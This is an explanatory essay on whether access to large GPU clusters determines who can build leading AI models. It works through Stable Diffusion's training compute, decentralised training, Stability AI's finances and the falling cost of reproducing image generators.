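# Does access to large computing clusters decide who can build leading AI models? Stable Diffusion and the prospects of decentralised training

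## The claim about Stable Diffusion and what training a model requires

Stable Diffusion is an AI system that produces pictures from written descriptions. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of the start-up Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich led the work, and Stability AI, also a young company, supplied the computers. The partners released the model in August 2022 and soon let anyone download it. Google had built a comparable image generator, Imagen, but kept it private. OpenAI let people use its own, DALL-E 2, but filtered what they could ask for. A small group of outsiders had come close to two of the richest laboratories in the field. Observers disagreed about how, and their disagreement is about who can get compute, the processing power used to train or run a model.

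Benaich and Hogarth (2022), in *State of AI Report 2022*, an annual survey by two technology investors, wrote that "the lowered cost of and access to compute" had let small, previously unknown labs reach the state of the art, contrary to the common view that AI research would become concentrated in a few large companies. Their examples were Stability AI and Midjourney, which both make image generators. They put the cost of training Stable Diffusion below $600,000 and saw in its release a "fundamental shift". Benaich told the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn, "Progress is not centralized" (Kahn, 2022, *Big tech has not monopolized big A.I. models*). *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, published by The Decoder, argues that many companies can afford such a sum, so the cost of training need not leave the field to firms like OpenAI.

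Two months before the survey came out, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had instead stressed that the researchers behind the model had "a really big GPU cluster" (Clark, 2022, *Import AI 300*). A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI. A cluster is a large number of GPUs in one place, on a network fast enough for them to train one model together. Stability AI said it had used a cluster of 4,000 A100s, a high-end Nvidia chip, and Clark pointed out that very few labs had even a thousand GPUs. Taken a little further than Clark took it, his remark supports the opposite reading of the episode, that the outsiders caught up only because one backer rented a cluster that hardly anyone else could have rented. Amazon's *Stability AI selects AWS as its preferred cloud provider* (2022) lists a cluster with thousands of chips, advanced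 expertise and months of training among the requirements for models of this kind. Amazon rents out such clusters, so it has a commercial interest in making this claim.

Both camps concede a good deal. Benaich and Hogarth wrote in the same survey that Nvidia still firmly controlled the hardware, and they added in a later summary that access to chips and large training budgets still shaped who could run leading experiments. Import AI (2022) highlighted their finding that universities did almost none of the large-scale work. Kahn noted that EleutherAI, a research collective often cited as proof of openness, had trained its language model free of charge on Google's chips in Google's data centres. Such an arrangement does provide access to computing, but only for as long as Google chooses to offer it.

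Statements by Björn Ommer, the professor whose group designed the method, support both readings. In LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), he credits the extra computing power and training examples with making the model one of the most powerful of its kind. The following year he told Forbes that, as far as he knew, Stability AI had not even heard of the work when his group created it. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) quotes him as saying, "They jumped on this wagon only later on." Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, replied that the company had repeatedly described itself as one collaborator among several. Ommer's two remarks are consistent, since his group created the design without the cluster, which by his account later contributed a lot to the finished model.

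The $600,000 price is also weak evidence, because it covers only one training run at market rates. A lab that wants a cluster available for months of experiments pays far more. Business Insider reported that Stability AI had spent more than $50 million on operations and cloud services, a figure that Stability AI also published on its own website.

The claim that "the cluster mattered" can mean three things. The first is that the project needed a minimum number of GPUs, without which it would have failed or taken years. The second is that a larger cluster gave an advantage, so that among labs already above that minimum, the one with more compute got the better model. The third is that the GPUs had to be in one cluster, and the same number spread among universities, small firms and private homes could not have done the job.

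The answers can differ. Cheaper chips may lower the threshold every year while the edge stays as large as ever, so that newcomers keep entering the field but still produce weaker models. If scattered GPUs can train a model together, even a high threshold excludes only those who cannot find partners. Benaich and Hogarth's evidence is mostly about the threshold and less about the edge. The Decoder, though optimistic about costs, judged DALL-E 2 the better performer at the time.

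### What happens in a training run

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large training runs from the AI company Hugging Face, divides each training step into three parts. The forward pass runs some examples through the model. The backward pass calculates the gradient, a list with one small correction for each parameter. The update then applies the corrections.

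A model with a single parameter, *w*, can illustrate training. The model multiplies its input by *w*, and the right value, unknown at the start, is 3. Training begins at *w* = 2. The first example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The model produces 4, which is 2 too low. If squared error is used to measure how bad the output is, the gradient is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8. The update moves *w* by a small fraction of that amount in the opposite direction. If the fraction is 0.05, *w* rises from 2 to 2.4. The next example moves it closer to 3. Real training uses the same procedure with millions or billions of parameters and a batch of examples at each step.

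Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a type of model that turns random noise into a picture step by step. To train one, engineers take a real image with its caption, add a known amount of random noise, and have the network estimate the noise they added. The difference between the estimate and the actual noise is the error used to compute the gradient, as described above. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the network's estimate a little at a time, with the user's text guiding each estimate. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022) reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that powerful diffusion models that work directly on pixels often take hundreds of GPU-days to train. Their method works on a compressed version of the picture, which requires much less computation.

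Using a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Stable Diffusion makes a picture in a few seconds on a consumer graphics card with under 10 gigabytes of memory, according to Stability AI. Anyone with a decent gaming computer could run it, so the dispute over clusters concerns who can train such a model.

### Counting the work

The simplest measure of a training run is the GPU-hour, one GPU working for one hour. Three GPUs that run for eight hours use 24 GPU-hours. But a new chip does much more arithmetic in an hour than an old one, so researchers also count FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives two ways to count them.

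One way to estimate the computation used in a training run is to multiply the chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the run achieved. The share is typically 30 to 50% in large runs, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. OpenAI's ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which can do 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% of peak speed, the run used about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

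The other way starts from the model. For language models there is a handy rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the count covers all the text the model processes in training. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor of 6. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass adds 4 more, twice as many, because it computes both a correction for each layer's parameters and an error signal to pass back to the previous layer.

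The rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for training a small language model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. A V100 running at 30% of its peak would need about 890 hours, or 37 days. Sixty-four of them would need 14 hours if exchanging results took no time. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some four million times as much as the small model.

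The rule does not directly apply to image generators. Many of them contain layers that apply the same small set of parameters at every position in the picture, so each parameter is used in far more calculations than the formula allows for. For Stable Diffusion, the GPU-hours are the better starting point.

### Why the network counts as well as the chips

Mostaque put the Stable Diffusion run at about 150,000 GPU-hours, which would take a single GPU about 17 years. Developers spread training over many GPUs to finish sooner, and also because one GPU may not have enough memory. By the *Playbook*'s figures, training a language model with seven billion parameters takes at least 112 gigabytes of memory, and a high-end H100 chip holds 80.

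Data parallelism is the standard way to save time. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. The GPUs then average their gradients and all make the same update. In the one-parameter model, suppose one GPU takes the example above and gets a gradient of −8, while another takes the input 1 with the correct output 3 and gets −2. The average is −5, so both GPUs move *w* from 2 to 2.25. Their copies stay identical, and together they process two examples in the time one GPU takes to process one.

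*The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives a more realistic example, in which each training step processes 1,024 stretches of text and each GPU can hold two at a time. With 128 GPUs, each must do four rounds before the update, while with 512, one round is enough. Up to about that size, the GPUs can exchange some gradients while still computing others, so the exchange adds little delay. With many hundreds or thousands of GPUs, the exchange takes too long to overlap fully with the computation, and each added GPU contributes less.

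All this depends on the interconnect, the network that joins the GPUs. The image network in Stable Diffusion has 860 million parameters, according to 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code*, so its gradient contains 860 million numbers. At 32 bits each, they take up about 3.4 gigabytes, and in plain data parallelism every machine has to send and receive that much at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. If downloads ran no faster, one exchange would take about 15 minutes. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, it would take roughly half a second. If the arithmetic for a step took five seconds, the GPU on the home connection would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

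Larger models take even longer to train over home connections. Epoch AI estimated that for a language model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days. The run needs some 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years. Methods that let machines train alone for many steps between exchanges cut this time enormously, but the delay without them explains why the industry built clusters and why buyers look at more than the number of chips. In *Behind the Compute*, Stability AI advertises a later machine partly on its interconnect, which is six times as fast as the one in the 2022 cluster.

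### Two meanings of "decentralised"

Training a model on scattered GPUs instead of one cluster is often called decentralised training, a term that covers two quite different arrangements. In multi-site training, one owner trains a single model across several of its own data centres. In pooled training, independent owners combine their GPUs over the internet to train a single model.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complained that policy debates confuse multi-site training runs with pooled ones, and proposed calling the first "distributed" and the second "decentralised". Usage has stayed mixed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* is about a single 10-gigawatt run over some two dozen sites on 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, a project for a giant company. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare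 — yet* mentions Google DeepMind's first Gemini model, which the company trained in several of its own data centres. "Distributed" is also ambiguous, since engineers have long used it for any run on more than one GPU.

Companies train models across several sites mainly to get enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 used well over 100 megawatts, and finding that much power in one place is hard. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Those links are slow for a cluster but still some 30 to 80 times as fast as the home connection above. Such runs are good evidence that distance no longer prevents companies from training a model across sites. But they don't help a lab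 without data centres, and they may well strengthen the companies that have them.

Pooled training could have helped a group in the position Ommer's was in before Stability AI became involved. The usual example is INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on GPUs from several contributors on different continents. Prime Intellect still organised the work. Kryś and colleagues reserve "decentralised" for runs without a central coordinator, but they acknowledge that no project had fully reached that state by 2025. Who owns the GPUs is a more useful test of decentralisation than whether a run has a central coordinator.

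A few proposals fall in between. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* considers linking clusters across Europe that are each too small to train a leading model. The machines would be in professional data centres, as in a multi-site run, but no single company would own them all. RAND expects pooling to meaningfully ease problems with electricity supply and political coordination, but not Europe's shortage of chips, because linking clusters adds no GPUs.

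## How Stable Diffusion was trained and what the cluster contributed

The design behind Stable Diffusion predates Stability AI's involvement. Rombach and colleagues first published it in December 2021 as latent diffusion. Four of the five researchers worked in Ommer's group, which had recently moved from Heidelberg to Munich, and the fifth, Esser, worked at Runway.

The training images came from LAION, a non-profit group that compiles links to captioned images on the web and gives the lists away. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes its largest collection, which has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. In the Weights & Biases interview *Emad Mostaque*, Mostaque said that the largest open collection before LAION's held 100 million images.

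Stable Diffusion also relied on work by OpenAI, which took no part in the project. The model processes the user's text with CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions and then released. The engineers used CLIP unchanged, so they needed no compute to train it. LAION also used CLIP to remove pairs in which the text did not fit the picture. Some of the compute behind Stable Diffusion was therefore OpenAI's, and no account of the model's cost includes it.

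Besides the GPUs, Stability AI provided some expertise. Its launch notice credits one of its own developers, Katherine Crowson, with ideas about steering diffusion models, and also acknowledges help from LAION and EleutherAI.

### How latent diffusion saves compute

A 512 × 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel. Many of them record detail that hardly anyone notices, such as the direction in which each blade of grass in a meadow points, an example Ommer gives in LMU's *Structures in the fog* (2023). A diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all these numbers at every training step.

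Latent diffusion divides the job between two networks, which engineers train one after the other. They begin with an autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that grid. In Stable Diffusion the latent is a grid of 64 by 64 points with four numbers at each, or 16,384 numbers in all, one forty-eighth of the original. The engineers then leave the autoencoder alone and train the diffusion model on latents. For each example they minimise

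error = ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖²

where ε is the noise they added, z_t is the latent after they added it, t is the amount of noise, y is the caption and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. A pixel-based model uses the same formula with a picture in place of the latent. To make a new image, the program denoises a random latent and runs the decoder once at the end. One autoencoder can serve many diffusion models, so a lab pays for it only once.

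Rombach and colleagues tested how far to shrink the picture. They trained several versions of the model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each on a single A100 for two million steps. They scored the results by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones (lower is better). The version that shrank each side of the picture eightfold beat the pixel-based version by 38 points. Shrinking each side only twofold left training slow, and shrinking it 32-fold lost too much detail.

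The team also compared their method with ADM, OpenAI's leading pixel-based model. ADM scored 10.94 after 916 days of computing on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. A latent model scored 10.56 after an estimated 271 V100-days. The team calculated that figure by assuming that the A100 they used was 2.2 times as fast as a V100. It excludes the autoencoder, which took another 29 V100-days. In a different test, filling in missing parts of pictures, latent models trained at least 2.7 times as fast as a pixel-based one.

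These savings are large, but much smaller than the compression might suggest. The latent model in the ADM comparison handled one-sixteenth as many numbers per picture but needed almost a third as much compute, presumably because the network does a lot of arithmetic on each remaining point.

In the paper, the team cited scarce compute as the reason for the work, writing that only a small fraction of the field had the resources to train the best pixel-based models. A group with plenty of GPUs would have had less reason to look for a more efficient method.

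### The same design with one GPU and with 256

The 2022 paper includes a text-to-image model that the team trained on a single A100. Mostly the same people later trained the same kind of model on Stability AI's GPUs. The two runs can be compared because CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, a technical summary that Rombach and Esser wrote for Ommer's group, describes the later one.

| | Text-to-image model in the 2022 paper | Stable Diffusion v1-4 |
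|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1 A100 | 256 A100s |
| Training steps | 390,000 | 1,171,000 |
| Pictures per step | 680 | 2,048 |
| Pictures processed, with repeats | 0.27 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Picture size in pixels | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 for 80% of steps |
| Source of pictures | LAION's earlier set of 400 million | English part of LAION-5B |

The single-GPU model already reached an FID of 12.63 on a common test with captioned photographs. GLIDE, an OpenAI model with four times as many parameters, had reached 12.24. So a university group with a good idea could come close to the published state of the art on one GPU, at least for small pictures and on this measure.

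With 256 GPUs, the team could process nine times as many pictures during training, most of them with four times the area. Ommer's praise for the extra compute and data is therefore credible, but the table does not isolate the effect of compute. The later model was also trained on pictures that LAION had filtered for attractiveness, and it used CLIP to encode text, whereas the earlier model's text encoder was trained from scratch. CompVis published no score that would allow a direct comparison on the same test.

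### The size of the run

Stable Diffusion was trained with ordinary data parallelism on 32 machines with eight A100s each. Each GPU processed two batches of four pictures before the machines exchanged gradients, which gives 32 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 2,048 pictures per step. The model card lists a total of 150,000 GPU-hours on Amazon's cloud. The Decoder reported that Mostaque gave the same number of GPUs and hours and put the market price at $600,000, which works out at $4 per GPU-hour.

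The figure of 150,000 A100-hours comes from the model card, though some later papers cite the 2022 research paper for it. The models in the research paper took far less compute to train. The one that beat ADM took about 3,000 A100-hours, a fiftieth as much.

Dividing 150,000 hours by 256 GPUs gives 586 hours, or about 24 days. Other numbers of GPUs would have taken as long as this, if adding GPUs cost nothing in efficiency:

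| GPUs | Time for 150,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 years |
| 64 | 98 days |
| 256 | 24 days |
| 4,000 | 38 hours |

The work can also be expressed in FLOP. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the run achieved 30% of that, the total is

150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

or about one ten-thousandth of what xAI later spent on Grok 4. The true figure could be half as large or less if the engineers did much of the arithmetic at higher precision, which is slower.

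In its launch notice, Stability AI wrote that it had trained the model on its "4,000 A100 Ezra-1 AI ultracluster over the last month", referring to a cluster it rented from Amazon. This seems to differ from the first account, but the two agree if the run used only part of the cluster, since 256 GPUs are 6.4% of 4,000 and 24 days is close to a month. All 4,000 GPUs would have delivered nearly 2.9 million GPU-hours in a month, some 19 times what the run used. Ezra-1 may also have been incomplete at the time. In a reply to Forbes that PetaPixel quoted, Mostaque said that Amazon finished the dedicated cluster in August 2022, the month of the release.

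Clark's remark about "a really big GPU cluster" was therefore true of what Stability AI had rented, but the training run needed only about a sixteenth of it. A hundred GPUs would have finished the run in two months. Eight GPUs, which a university group might own in a single machine, would have taken from the summer of 2022 until the autumn of 2024, and the result would have been badly out of date by then. The minimum for a project like this in 2022 was probably several dozen GPUs for a few months.

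Public machines of that size existed. Mostaque compared Ezra-1 with JUWELS Booster, a German research supercomputer with 3,744 GPUs, and with Cambridge-1, then the fastest in Britain, with 640. Cambridge-1 could have completed the run in about ten days. But Mostaque said researchers had to wait six to twelve months for time on such machines. He was selling faster access, so he had an interest in making the alternative look slow. If he was roughly right, Stability AI helped the Munich group mainly by saving it most of a year of waiting.

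The team could not have used the same methods to train the model on 256 GPUs in 256 different homes. The 150,000 GPU-hours cover about 1.37 million steps, counting every version of the model on the model card, or one step every 1.5 seconds. With one exchange per step, at the 15 minutes the first section gives for a home connection, the exchanges alone would have taken about 40 years.

### What the other GPUs were for

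In the November 2022 Weights & Biases interview, Mostaque said, "We can say we went overboard on compute," and explained that spare GPUs had let researchers try different things. He thought most researchers had enough compute for one training run, perhaps with half as much again in reserve, which he called "the wrong way to have breakthroughs".

A team that can make only one training attempt has to choose a safe design. The $600,000 price and the 150,000 hours both leave out failed attempts and trials of different settings. It is not known how much of Ezra-1's time went into those for Stable Diffusion, so the model's total compute was higher than the published figure.

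Much of the cluster served other projects. According to a Forbes article excerpted by OSnews, Stability AI's researchers also used the GPUs to build models for audio, video and 3D objects. Mostaque described grants to outside groups working on music, language and biology, ranging from a single A100 to 500. The largest would have been about twice the allotment for Stable Diffusion. According to Slashdot's *Stability AI Reportedly Ran Out of Cash To Pay Its Bills*, an outside researcher told Forbes that their project, later cancelled, had received at least $2.5 million worth of compute in four months. At $4 per GPU-hour, that is over 600,000 GPU-hours, four times the Stable Diffusion run.

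A run on 6.4% of the cluster produced the company's most famous result, while at least one much larger grant produced no finished model. This fits Mostaque's argument, since nobody knows beforehand which experiment will succeed, but it fits equally well with the view that Stability AI rented far more than it could sensibly use.

### The compute behind DALL-E 2, Imagen and Midjourney

Google's Imagen is the best documented of Stable Diffusion's rivals. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Google's paper on it, lists 256 TPU v4 chips for the main network, which makes pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, and 128 for the networks that enlarge them. The TPU v4 is Google's AI chip, with a peak speed slightly below an A100's. Google therefore used about as much hardware at a time for Imagen's main network as Stable Diffusion's team used for its model.

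Google may have used its hardware for longer than Stable Diffusion's training took. It trained each network for 2.5 million steps of 2,048 pictures, or 5.1 billion pictures counting repeats, about twice as many as Stable Diffusion processed. Nobody can work out the total compute without knowing how many days Google's training took. Google had no great advantage in data, since about 400 million of its roughly 860 million image-text pairs came from LAION's public collection.

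The only figure for DALL-E 2 is a competitor's guess. Mostaque wrote in July 2022 that OpenAI's model had "probably" taken a million A100-hours, nearly seven times the figure for Stable Diffusion, but he had no inside knowledge. His estimate covered all of DALL-E 2's training, including the network that links text with images. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, explains that OpenAI trained that network, a version of CLIP, on about 650 million captioned pictures, froze it, and then trained two more models that use it. Stable Diffusion's 150,000 hours exclude CLIP, which OpenAI had already trained, so a like-for-like ratio would be smaller than seven.

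Even less is known about Midjourney. Mostaque said he had given the company a grant for its first A100s, for the test version of its service. According to PetaPixel, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told Forbes that Stability AI had made only a "very small" financial donation. Mostaque also said that Midjourney's third version relied partly on Stable Diffusion, while the fourth was completely different. Epoch AI has suggested that several commercial image and video generators may have used nearly as much training compute as the largest training runs, though this is not based on measurements.

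On this evidence, the compute gap between Stable Diffusion and Imagen could have been small, and the gap to DALL-E 2 was perhaps severalfold rather than a hundredfold. Stable Diffusion is therefore a poor test of whether a small group can beat a much larger one by cleverness alone. It shows that a small group could get close when leading image models were still cheap enough to train that a start-up could match the hardware.

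That situation was already changing. In the same interview, Mostaque said he knew of three clusters under construction, each with 20,000 H100s and about 15 times as powerful as his own.

### Paying for the cluster

Stability AI struggled to pay its bills from the start. In *Inside the $1 billion love affair*, an investigation for Fortune, Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) quote a former employee who called the early finances "very hand-to-mouth" and said the company was behind on its payments to Amazon until the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led a $101 million funding round in the autumn of 2022. The training run that made Stability AI famous had thus taken place on a cluster the company could not yet pay for, and investors who admired the result then covered the debt.

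In November 2022 Mostaque told Weights & Biases that compute was "no longer really a bottleneck" and that better data would matter more. A year later compute was the company's largest expense. Data Center Dynamics reported that an internal forecast from October 2023, obtained by Forbes, put compute spending for the year at $99 million. *Instability at Stability AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the same forecast put total costs at $153 million and revenue at $11 million, which makes compute about two-thirds of the costs and nine times the revenue. At $4 per GPU-hour, $99 million would have paid for about 165 training runs the size of Stable Diffusion's.

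The company could not pay these bills. According to the forecast, it had underpaid Amazon by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million August bill at the end of October. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs. In late 2023 Stability AI announced that it was building its next supercomputer with Intel's Gaudi 2 chips. It cited their lower price and quick delivery, since some other suppliers quoted waits of up to a year.

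Stability AI's other idea was to rent out the GPUs it was itself renting. In its October forecast, the company expected this business to bring in $139 million in 2024, about 98% of all revenue. One former employee told Forbes that this was "some of the dirtiest feeling stuff".

The price of compute did much of the damage to Stability AI. Mathews and Garfinkle point out that Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, while Stability AI had no such partner to absorb its cloud costs. But their sources also describe a firm without a settled business plan, which gave its models away and looked for income elsewhere. They report that Mostaque was hard to reach and that relations with investors had broken down. A large cluster did not make up for the lack of a product that people paid for. A better-run company might have rented a quarter as many GPUs and started charging for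 a product earlier.

Mostaque resigned on 23 March 2024. Stability AI announced in its *News & Updates* that he had done so "to pursue decentralized AI". He told Fortune that he meant models for particular nations and fields of science, and the protocols and infrastructure to connect them. This is broader than pooled training, though the two could be combined.

Stability AI survived. Later in 2024, new investors invested in the company and Prem Akkaraju became chief executive. The film director James Cameron joined the board, and Amazon began offering the company's most advanced image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, to its cloud customers.

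### Who made the model, and where they went

The collaborators began to quarrel about ownership within two months of the release. In October 2022 Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Stability AI asked Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. *Legal issue(s)*, the site's record of the dispute by julien-c, includes a reply from Runway's chief executive. He denied any breach, wrote that Esser and Rombach had developed the model, and thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI withdrew its request.

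The word "donation" implied that Stability AI had no more claim to the model than the donor of a microscope has to a discovery. Stability AI could reply that version 1.5 would not have existed without the donated GPUs. Mostaque usually took a middle position. He told Weights & Biases, when Rombach was already working for him, that Esser and Rombach were the lead authors, that his company provided computing support, and that attribution should go to those who had earned it.

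The arrangement did not last, and the main Stable Diffusion researchers quit before Mostaque resigned, according to Sumability's *Stability AI Struggles After Bold Claims Unravel*, a digest of the Forbes investigation. Rombach and several of his old co-authors founded a new company, Black Forest Labs. It launched in August 2024 with an image generator called FLUX.1 and $31 million from investors, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. Less than a year earlier, Stability AI had looked into reselling the firm a cluster of A100s.

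The researchers' departure from Stability AI is more informative than the argument over credit because it separated the people from the cluster. Stability AI kept the brand, the GPU contracts and the debts, while the researchers took their knowledge with them and released a new model within months. If the cluster had been harder to replace than the researchers, Stability AI should have kept its lead.

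The researchers still needed compute, and they raised the money to buy it. Their first $31 million was about 50 times the price of the Stable Diffusion run. By October 2026 they had raised more than $450 million in total, according to movetheneedle.news, including a round announced in December 2025 that valued the company at $3.25 billion. Investors put in this much because of what the team had already made, partly on Stability AI's GPUs. An equally gifted group without a famous model would have found it much harder to raise the money, and might never have had the chance to show what it could do.

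By late 2026 Black Forest Labs had only about 100 people, in Freiburg and San Francisco, but was still competing with the largest companies. Its July 2026 model, FLUX 3, learned from images, video, sound and action prediction together, according to a press release from Black Forest Labs (2026). In October the company released a smaller open-weight version, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that this version has 5.6 billion parameters, over six times as many as Stable Diffusion's image network. In the company's own tests, it outperformed larger open-weight models. Like Stable Diffusion, it can run on a consumer graphics card.

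Black Forest Labs released its strongest image model, FLUX 3.1 Image, on 3 December 2026. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) advertises it as the fastest leading image model, making a picture in three seconds. In outside rankings based on comparisons between models, it scored above Google's Nano Banana 2.1. It also ranked 14 places above its predecessor, FLUX 3 Image, which was less than five months old and so had ranked no higher than fifteenth. The company claims better quality than "almost every other model", which concedes that it does not lead on quality.

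## Falling costs for older capabilities, rising costs for the best models

Stable Diffusion soon became much cheaper to reproduce. MosaicML, a start-up that sold model training as a service, published its first price in January 2023. Its benchmark estimated that training would take 12.8 days on 256 A100s, or 78,735 GPU-hours, and cost $160,000. Writing in a newsletter for the company, dblalock (2023) called this a quote at which customers could order a model. He attributed the saving almost entirely to better systems engineering, since the training method was much the same. The benchmark measured speed, not picture quality.

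It also showed that faster training costs more. On eight A100s the job would take 259 days but only 49,696 GPU-hours, or $99,000. Using 256 GPUs cut the training time twentyfold but raised the bill by about 60%, presumably in large part because GPUs in a bigger group spend more of their time exchanging gradients.

A few months later MosaicML trained a model that it considered comparable to Stable Diffusion 2, released in late 2022, for $47,700. In *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, Patel, Yuen and colleagues estimated that repeating the run would take 128 A100s 6.8 days, or 21,000 GPU-hours, and cost less than $42,000 if nothing broke down. They concluded that training an image model from scratch was "within reach for everyone", which overstated how many people could afford $42,000 and also served to advertise MosaicML.

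GPU-hours are a safer basis for comparison than dollars, because dollar estimates vary with the assumed rental price of a GPU. Mostaque put the original cost of Stable Diffusion at $600,000, while *PIXART-α* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) put it at $320,000 for the same 150,000 A100-hours because it assumed a lower rental price. *Import AI 328* (Clark, 2023) gave a figure of about $300,000.

Chen's team, based at Huawei and several universities, trained PixArt-α on 64 older V100s for about 26 days. They calculated that this equalled 753 A100-days, or 18,000 A100-hours, which is 12% of Stable Diffusion's total, and would cost $28,400. Like the Munich group, they assumed that an A100 is 2.2 times as fast as a V100. With the fivefold speed-up they thought possible for this type of network, the total would be 332 A100-days. PixArt-α scored an FID of 7.32 on the usual test with captioned photographs,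 against the 9.62 they list for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (lower is better). They distrusted FID because other researchers had found that better scores on this test tended to go with less attractive pictures, so they also had 50 people rank pictures made from 300 prompts. PixArt-α beat Stable Diffusion 2 by a small margin on picture quality and a large one on fidelity to the prompt.

The steepest well-documented drop came in 2024, when Sehwag, Kong and colleagues trained a model called MicroDiT in 2.6 days on a single machine with eight H100s (*Stretching Each Dollar*). The run used about 500 GPU-hours and cost $1,890. They found an H100 to be 2.5 times as fast as an A100, so the run was equivalent to about 1,270 A100-hours. Stable Diffusion took 118 times as many.

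MicroDiT seems about as good as early Stable Diffusion, though the comparison depends on the measure. Its FID was 12.66, worse than the 11.18 that Sehwag's team measured for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and almost identical to the 12.63 of the Munich group's single-GPU model from 2022, so by FID alone there had been no progress. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, MicroDiT scored 0.46 out of 1, against 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.50 for version 2.1. It could not write even simple words in its pictures.

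In 2025 Photoroom, which makes photo-editing software, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for 1024-pixel pictures in under ten days on 32 H200s, a newer Nvidia chip, according to its *We're open-sourcing our text-to-image model and the process behind it*. Photoroom's *PRX Part 3* (2026) describes a 24-hour run on 32 H200s, combining the techniques that had worked best, for about $1,500. This run only tested the combination, and Photoroom trained its released model separately. A product can need far more computing. Slides in Lim (2025), *Training a foundation image model and deploying it to millions of users*, show how a Photoroom model drew a bottle of wine after 200, 1,300, 11,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours. The last figure is about 65 times the GPU-hours used in the later 24-hour test.

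The cheapest run dates from November 2026 and cost $49. *Asuka-FM* (Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model for 149 hours on one RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The model has 206 million parameters, about a quarter as many as Stable Diffusion's image network.

| Model | Hardware | GPU-hours | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 (2022) | 256 A100s | 150,000 | $600,000 | GenEval 0.43 (version 1.5) |
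| MosaicML's quote (January 2023) | 256 A100s | 78,735 | $160,000 | Speed test only |
| MosaicML's reproduction (2023) | 128 A100s | 21,000 | $42,000–47,700 | "Comparable" to Stable Diffusion 2 |
| PixArt-α (2023) | 64 V100s | 40,000 (18,000 on A100s) | $28,400 | FID 7.32 |
| MicroDiT (2024) | 8 H100s | 500 (1,270 on A100s) | $1,890 | FID 12.66, GenEval 0.46 |
| Photoroom's test run (2026) | 32 H200s | 768 | $1,500 | Test of the recipe |
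| Asuka-FM (2026) | 1 RTX 4090 | 149 | $49 | "Competitive", according to its makers |

### Why the cost fell

Better captions let a model learn more from each picture. Many of LAION's captions describe the image badly. Chen and colleagues give the example of "2018 Kawasaki Jet Ski Ultra 310LX in Unionville, Virginia". They used LLaVA, a model that describes images, to write new captions, and for this picture it described a smiling man riding a green and white jet ski. LAION's captions contain an average of 6.4 nouns per image, compared with 20.9 for LLaVA's. With captions like these, PixArt-α needed only 25 million images, about 1% of what Stable Diffusion 1.5 used. The largest *CommonCanvas* model also used machine-written captions, and it did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2 in human evaluations with a set of images less than 3% as large as LAION's.

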